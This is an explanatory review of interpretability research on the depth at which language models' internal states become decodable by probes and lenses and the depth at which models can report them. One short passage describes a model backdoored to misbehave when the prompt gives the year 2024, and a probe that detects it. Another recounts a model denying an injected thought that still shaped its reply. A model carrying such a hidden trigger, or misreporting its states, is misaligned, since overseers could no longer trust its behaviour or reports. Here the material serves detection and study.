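# At what depth language models' internal states become decodable and at what depth they become reportable

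## Layers, the tools that read them, and what counts as a report

Large language models compute each word of their output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer passes its results to the next as activations, which are long lists of numbers that researchers can record. Researchers can often use activations from the middle layers to determine what the model is about to answer, whether it treats a statement as true, or whether it is about to refuse. The model's own account of the same states is usually weaker and sometimes missing. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), for example, simple classifiers read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to assign three labels for what a query required. The classifiers got all three labels right 94% of the time, compared with 68% when the model stated the labels itself.

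An outside tool can first read a model's internal state at some layer, and the model's answer about that state forms at some layer too, possibly a much later one. Comparing these layers bears on how far people can rely on what a model says about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) motivates research on this subject with the hope that models could report their beliefs, goals and uncertainties, which would spare researchers the work of reverse-engineering them.

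### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a series of layers. It uses the vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Then it picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again from the first layer. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer.

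Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For the token at hand it compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from that token and from each earlier one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and mixes the tokens' "value" vectors in those proportions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Both add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out (leaving aside some rescaling between steps):

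hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output of layer l + MLP output of layer l

The running vector h is the residual stream. At layer l it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers up to l have added. So whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

Gemma3-27B, an open Google model that appears often in this literature, has 62 layers, and its residual stream holds 5,376 numbers for each token. Because models differ in their number of layers, researchers often give a layer's relative depth, its position as a percentage of the whole stack. Layer 37 of Gemma3-27B is at roughly 60%.

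### Which layers can read which

A layer takes its input from the layer below it, at the same token and, through attention, at earlier tokens. It never receives input from a higher layer. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) described this as a limitation of the transformer, because the lower layers cannot use the high-level results the model has already computed for earlier text.

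Layers above l can read a state written at layer l, both at the token where it arose and at every later token. Layers at or below l can access it only through a token the model outputs, which re-enters at the first layer as ordinary input. This route carries very little information. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put its capacity at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, since a token only identifies one of those entries. The residual stream at the same position holds thousands of numbers.

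Gemma3-27B's layers are numbered 0 to 61. If a state forms at layer 37, the 24 layers above it (38 to 61) can read it, at that token and at each later one. If it forms at layer 60, only layer 61 can. A longer text adds tokens at which those layers can read the state, but it doesn't add layers. Each step that builds on the state has to happen at least one layer above the previous step, so a chain that starts from layer 37 can have at most 24 steps unless the model writes something out along the way.

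The limit shows up in tests. Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to track the values of variables through a toy program of 100 statements. Each update to a variable leaves its current value one layer higher, until no layers remain. With three variables, the standard transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, while one redesigned so that every layer could attend to all layers of earlier tokens reached 99.1%. Large pretrained models have a similar problem. Tirosh and colleagues cite work by Biran and others on two-step questions, where the model sometimes completes the first step too late for the remaining layers to finish the second. Copying the vector from the later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of those failures.

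Reporting an internal state is also a further step that builds on that state. A state that first appears near the last layer may therefore be readable by an outside tool but come too late for the model to do much with it before producing the next word. The number of layers a report takes has to be measured, because the rule alone does not determine it.

### Probes and lenses

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on activations from one layer. The usual kind is linear. It computes

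ŷ = g(W·hₗ + b)

where ŷ is the predicted property, g turns the raw score into a prediction, and training sets the weights W and the offset b from labelled examples. If a linear probe predicts well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property, or at least something that goes along with it. The second possibility is a real nuisance. A probe for parts of speech can do well by picking up word frequency. One check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy survives. A more elaborate probe usually scores higher and tells researchers less, since it may compute the property itself instead of finding it. And a low score does not prove absence, because the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot express.

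Many probes return a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often grade these probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to misbehave whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in that direction. The AUROC exceeded 0.99, although none of the prompts used to find the direction contained the trigger.

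A lens needs no labels from the researcher. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer, as if the layers above did not exist:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling, U is the matrix that gives each vocabulary token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows which words that layer already favours. The method assumes that a middle layer encodes information in the format the output step expects, which is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. The lens also worked poorly on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where in most layers it was biased toward certain words by 4 to 5 bits relative to the model's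 real output.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens at layer l = softmax(U · norm(Aₗ·hₗ + bₗ))

Training picks the matrix Aₗ and the offset bₗ that bring the lens's word probabilities as close as possible to those of the model's last layer. This corrected most of the bias, but it also means that the tuned lens predicts the final output. On a two-step question, it may show the final answer at a layer where the model is still computing the intermediate one, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips such steps more than the plain logit lens does. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, instead identifies words that a layer's activations dispose the model to say now or later. All of these lenses are limited to single tokens, so they may miss a state with no one-token name even where a probe would find it.

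### Putting a known state in

There is no firm way to check a model's description of a naturally occurring state, because nobody has an independent record of what the model "had in mind". Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a vector that stands for a known concept and then asking the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced the test on Anthropic's Claude models.

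*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used nearly the same recipe on Gemma3-27B. To get a vector v for "bread", the experimenters gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted the average of the same recording over 100 unrelated words. Then they added a multiple of v back at the same layer while the model answered a different question:

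h₃₇ ← h₃₇ + α·v

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Layer 37 and α = 4 gave the best results on this model. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that they will inject a thought on half of the trials, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A response counts as detection if the model says there is an injected thought, and as identification if it names the concept.

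A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false positive rate, the share of trials without an injection on which the model still claims to notice one. The base version of Gemma3-27B, before the training that turns it into an assistant, claimed detection on about 40% of injected trials, but its false positive rate was 42%. The assistant version detected 38% on average across 500 concepts, with no false positives. For yes-or-no answers, the two rates convert into an AUROC, (1 + detection rate − false positive rate) / 2, with ties counting half. This puts self-reports on the same scale as probes, and gives about 0.69 for the assistant and 0.49, or guessing, for the base model. Lindsey's production models also gave no false positives in 100 trials, which is good evidence of a low rate, though a true rate of up to about 3% is consistent with this result.

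Unlike probes and lenses, injection establishes cause and effect. If the answers differ between injected and untouched trials, the added vector caused the difference. This does not show that the model would notice a state that arose in the ordinary way, since nothing in training resembles a vector added from outside. The vector may also have effects beyond the concept it is named after, such as making the model more likely to answer yes in general, and experimenters need control questions to rule that out.

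### Decodable, used, reportable

Much confusion comes from mixing up three claims about a model's internal state. The state is decodable if an outside tool can read it from the activations. The model uses the state if it affects what the model goes on to do. The state is reportable if it changes what the model says about itself when asked, beyond what its prompt and output reveal.

Decodability is the weakest claim, because the residual stream keeps leftovers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a model had to give a value from its prompt and gave the wrong one. A linear probe on the last layer still picked out the correct value 74% of the time, among roughly 50 candidates. The right value was in the activations, nothing remained above it but the output step, and the model wrote a different value. So the state was decodable, while the model neither acted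 on it nor told it. (Whether a follow-up question could have drawn it out is a further matter, since later tokens can read whatever copies the lower layers hold.)

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by removing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using factual statements that the model was instructed to answer falsely. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers.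 Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, even though this changed the probe's score far more, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Six percent is not negligible, and the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other. These results suggest that a good truth probe picks up a mixture of features, and that the model depends heavily on some of them but very little on many others. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a starker result in a puzzle-solving network, where deleting the directions that probes relied on had about as much effect as deleting random ones.

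The mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects the model's answer can depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, the vectors for the image patches containing objects held an accurate count, but swapping those vectors for others hardly changed the answer, apparently because attention no longer carried information from them to where the answer forms. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only weakly from the same patches, yet swapping their vectors did change the answer. The layer where a probe does best may therefore hold information the model no longer uses.

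A model can also use a state and be unable to report it. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", Claude Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept clearly reached the output, but the model denied detecting it. Lindsey allows that some internal recognition may have occurred and been hidden by a trained habit of refusal, but that would still not be a report.

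Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state to count as a report. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. That dependence must run inside the model and not through text it has already written. Finally, the model must have registered the fact about itself before or while putting it into words. A model with a strong push toward "love" might answer "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything about itself, because "I am thinking about" is a natural way to begin and "love" is then the most likely next word. Lindsey did not demonstrate this last condition directly, but asking whether there is an injected thought, and not just what the thought is, gives indirect evidence for it, because a push toward the word "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes".

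The condition about text follows from the layer rule. In one of Lindsey's trials, with "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model first denied any injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, remarked that this was odd, and only then said it had detected something. By that point the word was in the text, available to the lowest layers and to any human reader. Lindsey's scoring counts such answers as failures because it requires the model to report a detection before it first mentions the concept.

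### Three different depths

Researchers in this field report three kinds of layer number. Decoding depth is the layer at which a probe or lens first recovers a state. Injection depth is the layer at which an experimenter adds a state. Report depth is the layer at which the model's answer about its own state forms. Subtracting one kind of depth from another does not give a delay. For example, if a state is readable at 40% of the model's depth and an injection works best at 65%, it does not follow that there is a delay of 25 points.

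Decoding depth depends on the tool as well as the model. On one passage of English text, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible ones from earlier layers of the same forward pass. A measured decoding depth is therefore best read as an upper bound, since the information may have been present in earlier layers.

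The experimenter chooses the injection depth, and an injected concept has no decoding depth of its own because it is in the activations as soon as it is added. Trying every layer finds the best place to inject but cannot by itself show why that layer is best. Lindsey and the Gemma3-27B experimenters both took each vector from the layer they added it to, so a layer may do well because it represents concepts cleanly or because the layers above it process the addition well. The positions in the text also differ, since probes often read a single token, such as the last one of the prompt, whereas Lindsey's injections ran from just before the question to the end of the answer.

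Finding the report depth takes another kind of experiment, which disables or swaps components above the injection to see where the answer comes from. In Gemma3-27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection depended most on the MLP in layer 45, whether the injection was at layer 29 or layer 37. The layer rule requires only that the report form in a layer above the state, unless the state has passed through written text.

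## When answers become readable and how many layers remain for a report

The later a state forms in a model's layers, the fewer layers remain for reporting it. Researchers have traced the model's choice of its next word through the layers more closely than any other kind of state. Their experiments give a fair idea of what the lower, middle and upper layers contribute. But different lenses can place the same answer at layers far apart, which complicates any argument that a state forms too late for the model to report it.

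### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested what each layer contributes in eight small models, four from the GPT-2 family and four from the Pythia family, with 12 to 48 layers each. In one experiment they deleted a single layer and passed the residual stream unchanged to the next one. In another they swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers kept more of it.

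The ends of the stack were the exception. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, and in the Pythia models swapping the last two layers did similar harm. Between the ends, swapping layers did less damage than deleting them. If two neighbouring layers can be swapped with little harm, neither relies much on the other's output, so 20 layers remaining above a state may amount to far fewer than 20 successive steps.

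From these results and some further measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work through four stages.

Models often receive a word or name as several tokens, and the lowest layers appear to combine them first, a step called detokenization. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, one attention head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token. Consistent with this account, deleting the first layer leaves the layers above without access to the immediate context.

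The feature engineering stage lasts until about the middle of the model. Its layers compute properties of the text, such as its sentiment or whether a statement is true. The evidence is partly that probe accuracy rose steeply over these layers in earlier studies, and partly that logit-lens readings hardly moved toward the final prediction. A probe may therefore decode a state easily well before the logit lens shows any sign of the answer.

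Prediction ensembling begins around halfway through the model, where the logit lens's predictions start to approach the final output. "Prediction neurons", MLP units that raise the scores of a small group of words, also grow more numerous in these layers, peaking at about 85% of the depth. They seem to work as a group. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "-ing", and probes that used several neurons did better than those that used only one.

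Residual sharpening happens in the last few layers, where more neurons lower the scores of particular words than raise them. This removes weak candidates, although in some Pythia models the prediction becomes less certain at the very end.

These findings describe averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that particular kinds of token probably follow a different pattern.

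### Frequent words first, fitting words later

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track individual predictions across the layers of four models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded, at every layer, which token the lens ranked first and how common that token is in Wikipedia as a whole.

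In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", more than 75% of the time. Only about a third of the model's final predictions come from that group. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these common tokens, and nearly all of the rare tokens that ranked first in layer 1. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little context, so a common word is the most likely guess, and later layers replace it as more context comes in.

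The layer at which the model's final choice first ranked top varied widely with the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions reached it at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. In answers of several tokens, the first token seemed to take the most computation. For three-token answers, Pythia's average was layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. By this measure, about five layers remain after the first token of a three-token answer reaches the top rank, compared with about 27 after a determiner does.

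On questions with fixed options, the lens showed two phases. The lower half of the layers moved the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of the ranking, and the upper half determined which of them ranked first. To check this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues ran a model on a multiple-choice question and replaced its activations at the answer position with activations from the same layer of another run, in which the model was judging whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when the replacement was made in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was made in the later layers. This switch occurred close to the layer indicated by the tuned lens in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

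The early guesses are weaker evidence, because a tuned lens could produce them without using the model's internal state. Its correction includes a fixed offset, bₗ, which training can use to favour common words whatever the input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the study of Claude models that introduced the Jacobian lens, found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the offset alone accounted for the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in roughly the first third of the layers.

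Gupta and colleagues tested for a different bias by retraining the lens with the word "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still one of the most common top-ranked tokens in early layers, so the result doesn't depend on how heavily training weighted that word. But the lens may return common words by default. It would then seem to find determiners very early because its default is often right for them. This possibility doesn't affect the later replacements or the overwriting experiment.

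### Why two lenses find the same answer at different layers

*Darkness Visible* (2026) illustrates how much lenses can differ. It applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, whose layers it numbers 0 to 11, and counted how often each lens's top word was correct.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
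| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The logit lens takes until layer 7 to do about as well as the tuned lens does at layer 5, so a 16% threshold for when the answer "appears" gives two different layers for the same forward passes. The gap was wider in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), where the logit lens showed "best" turning into its opposite, "worst", only at layers 9 to 11, and everything below looked like noise. The tuned lens made the start of the process visible six layers earlier.

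The two lenses give different depths partly because earlier layers encode information in a different format from the final layer, which the tuned lens corrects for and the logit lens does not. For that part of the difference, the tuned lens's earlier estimate of when an answer becomes readable is the correct one.

But the tuned lens can also show an answer too early. Because it is trained to predict the final output, it can learn that certain signals in the lower layers usually lead to a certain answer, and return that answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues show this on a question whose answer, "red", depends on an unstated intermediate step, "Mars". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" from lower to higher layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but it returned only fragments of words below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned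 lens returned "red" from 38% onward, with "Mars" lower in its ranking, if at all.

The same team assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step and counted how often each of the three lenses recovered it. The tuned lens did worst, and on two of the sets it recovered almost nothing. In those two, the next token was only a full stop or a line break, so predicting the output revealed nothing useful about the intermediate step. Yet the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's output from any layer. Both results follow from its being trained to predict that output.

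The later figure, from the logit lens, is more useful for some purposes, such as choosing where to steer a model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B on each of five kinds of task to find where adding a vector most strongly pushes the model toward a chosen answer. The layer where the logit lens was most accurate matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of the five tasks, compared with one for the tuned lens. On analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21 instead of 24, and adding the vector there had only 8% of the best layer's effect. An answer that the tuned lens can already predict may not yet be in a form that the output step can use.

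Neither lens finds the point at which the model becomes committed to producing an answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its internal state. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, the capital-city vector worked best at around layer 5 on average, while the logit lens couldn't read the answer before layer 30. The vector and the readable answer are different states. The vector probably specifies what to compute and the layers above carry it out, so for most of the layers in between there is no finished answer to read.

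### Whether the upper layers do new work

Remaining layers help a report only if the model can use them to build on what it has already computed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found little sign that the upper half of a model's layers is used this way. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed.

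Skipping a layer in the lower half of the model changed what the layers above it did much more than skipping one in the upper half, although both affected the model's next word about as strongly. The upper layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction mostly independently of one another. The logit lens supports this, since its top five words began to match the model's final top five at about the halfway point.

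The team also found no sign that models use more layers for questions with more reasoning steps or for harder maths. They then trained linear maps from the activations of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a larger, deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This result comes from a single pair of models. If it holds generally, relative depth is a sensible way to compare models, and having more layers doesn't automatically give a model more steps in which to describe itself.

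Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They used short family stories that end in an unfinished sentence. In one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The number of relations to combine ranged from 2 to 10, and every answer was a single token, so the model had to complete the final step in one pass through the layers. They chose the logit lens to measure how close each layer's state was to a directly readable answer, not what later layers would turn that state into.

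Across GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models of up to 14 billion parameters, words for family relations became readable around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger models, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. They describe their own evidence as limited for models that had no training on the task.

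In almost all of these models, the probability of the family words fell back somewhat in the last layers. The most striking case was Phi-4-Reasoning. On ten-relation stories, it ranked the right word first up to 50% of the time in intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the end. Its top token at the end was often a run of underscores, as in a fill-in-the-blank exercise, perhaps because this model is meant for a chat format that the experiment didn't use. Still, an answer can be readable in intermediate layers and never reach the output.

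### The argument from remaining layers

These findings suggest an explanation for why a model might fail to describe a state that a probe reads easily. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A layer can use a state only if a lower layer has already written it.
2. Describing a state takes further work, because the model has to register that the state is present and put this into words.
3. That work needs several successive layers.
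4. Some states settle only near the top of the stack.
5. The model therefore has too few layers left to describe those states.

The transformer's design determines which layers can read which, and a report very likely needs at least some further computation. The other two premises are less certain.

The best available figure for how many layers a report needs comes from the injection experiments on Gemma3-27B, where detection of a concept injected at layer 37 depended most on the MLP in layer 45, eight layers later. This is one model and an artificial kind of state, and the report may not be complete at layer 45. An answer that became readable at two-thirds of the depth, around layer 41 of that model, would still have 20 layers above it. If a report typically needed eight, that would be enough, and only a state that formed above roughly 85% of the depth would have too few.

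Counting the remaining layers may also be the wrong approach. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most even when the injection was 16 layers below, at layer 29. This suggests that whatever detects the state sits at a particular depth, rather than a set distance above the layer where the state forms. A state that formed at layer 50 would then come too late to be detected at that token, even though 11 layers remained. Csordás and colleagues found that models run much the same computation at the same depth however hard the problem is, which fits this interpretation.

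Most of the evidence about which states settle late concerns the next word, and the latest figures come from the logit lens. Lad and colleagues place the properties that people would most like models to report, such as whether a statement is true, in the feature-engineering stage in the lower half of the model. The argument is stronger against reports about the choice of word itself, such as which alternative the model nearly wrote.

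### What later tokens can recover

One objection is that people usually ask about a state after it has formed, and the model answers over many further tokens. Each of those tokens passes through every layer and can attend to information from earlier tokens.

This route works for some states. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a vector for a concept such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. They supplied the start of the reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, and let the model name the thought. In most trials it named the added concept. The vector did not make it write "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the stored state affected the output only when the model had to name the concept.

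Stored states are still subject to the layer rule, because later tokens can also read a state only in the layers above the one where it formed. Later tokens can instead recompute the result from the lower-layer features that produced the state. Such an answer would depend on the causes of the state, not on the state itself. It would usually be right, but it could be wrong where the upper layers had changed the outcome, as they did in Phi-4-Reasoning.

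Csordás and colleagues also tested how much later tokens draw on the upper layers. They skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain point in the text, then measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the upper half had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The measure was sensitive because it used the largest change found anywhere in the later text.

However, these were maths problems, and questions about the model's own state might use stored information that arithmetic doesn't. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, all layers had somewhat larger effects, but the contrast between the two halves remained. Skipping one layer at a time may also understate the layers' combined effect, since Lad and colleagues' models still worked well with a single layer removed. This limitation applies to both halves, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

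These depths also vary between models. In Qwen 3 32B, tokens hardly use information from one another in the lower layers, then take in most of the information from earlier text at around layer 40. In Curth and colleagues' stories, the family words became readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, although the models have similar designs. When the team retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the family words became readable much earlier, whereas lighter training of only the attention parts left the depth about the same.

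Therefore, no single percentage of depth marks the point in every model after which a state appears too late to report. The argument is strongest for a state that exists only in the top layers and that later tokens cannot recompute from lower layers. If detection depends on mechanisms at a fixed depth, reports should start to fail when a state first appears above that depth, even if many layers remain.

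## Probes for truth and correctness compared with what models say

Lad and colleagues propose that judgments of truth form in the lower half of a model, which would leave many layers for reporting them. Yet since 2022, several studies have found that probes separate true from false statements, or right from wrong answers, better than the model's own answers do. Some of these studies conclude that models contain more knowledge than their answers show. That conclusion requires giving the probe and the model the same test, which the studies often did not do.

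### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth signal without telling the probe which statements were true. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activations for both versions. To remove the trivial difference between the two words, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe to assign the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

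[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of the probabilities is near zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, and the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one option, were right 67.2% of the time. Some prompts also opened with wrongly answered questions, meant to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. The probe read the last layer by default, though it sometimes worked best in the middle layers.

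In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for statements labeled true or false. *Structured but Silent* reports that they found the activations tracked whether a statement was true even when the model's output was overconfident in a falsehood.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the model's written answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe, on a head in layer 14 of 32 (44% of the depth), reached 83.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The signal was mostly in the early to middle layers. Probe accuracy exceeded the accuracy of the model's written answers by 40%.

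The team also shifted the activations of the best heads in the direction associated with true answers. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, so the directions affect what the model writes. The 40% figure comes from comparing two different tasks. The probe classified finished answers as true or false, while the model had to write its own answers to questions designed to draw out false ones.

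In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that earlier probes had often read a token where the signal was weak. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal peaks at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer. Middle to later layers usually worked best. A probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 before the model had written anything, so it probably picked up whether the model was likely to get that question right.

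Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This helped most where the model showed no preference for the right answer, and in some of those cases accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points.

### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the probe and the model's outputs the same task, which was to rank candidate answers to a question. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every wrong one and calculated

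K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use the model's activations. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

The team tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade every answer. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on separate questions, at whichever layer did best on a development set. The three external scores were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability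 adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma was most likely to write "BMW". There were two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of writing the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Yet the probe gave its top candidate, "Volvo Buses", only a 46.5% chance of being correct. A perfect K requires only that the correct answers rank above the wrong ones, so the activations need not contain a confident judgment.

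On average, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score in every test, and Llama's gap was small because its P(True) score was strong. Asking a model whether a given answer is correct can therefore elicit some of what it fails to write on its own.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The probe can't have done this by favoring likely answers. Its correct training examples were the answers the models had ranked as most likely, so if it had learned to detect likelihood instead of correctness, it would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom.

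### What a query requires

The probes in *Structured but Silent* also outperform the model's stated answers, but they decode what a query requires rather than truth or, strictly, any fact about the model. The three labels record whether a query needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking.

The probes learned from 1,600 labelled queries. They read the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For the stated answers, the model received the definitions and four worked examples, then labelled the same 920 test queries. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

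| Label | Best layer of 32 | Probe | Stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 14 | 97.28% | 78.80% |
| Processing | 7 | 97.28% | 88.80% |
| Change in the world | 16 | 99.24% | 98.04% |
| All three correct | – | 94.02% | 68.04% |

On 29.6% of queries, the probes got all three labels right and the model did not. The reverse happened on 3.6%. The probes also did better than the models in tests on Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models of similar size, by 22 to 41 points once sampling error is included.

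A shortage of remaining layers does not explain this pattern. The model almost perfectly stated the label that the probe read best at layer 16, the highest of the best layers for the three labels. The gap was largest for a label that the probe read best at layer 14, with 18 layers still above it. Three labels in one model are a small sample, but Li and colleagues' best truth probe also had 18 layers above it.

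Looped models let researchers track more closely when information about an answer's quality becomes readable. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied the Ouro models, which run the same layers four times for every token. In the 48-layer version, a probe at layer 8 picked the best of several finished answers 40% of the time on the first pass, where chance was 28%. It reached 56% on the second pass and 63% on the third, by then as accurate as probes on the last layers. Layer 8 of the third pass is the 104th of 192 steps, so the probe reached this accuracy 54% of the way through the model's full depth.

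### What the probe learns from its labels

If the model has enough layers, it may be failing to express what it has computed. But the probe may also score higher because it was trained on labelled examples. In *Structured but Silent*, classifiers that saw only the text of the query got all three labels right on 83% to 86% of queries. The best of them beat Llama's stated answers by 18 points. Training on labelled examples alone could therefore account for 18 of the 26 points by which the probe beat Llama's stated answers.

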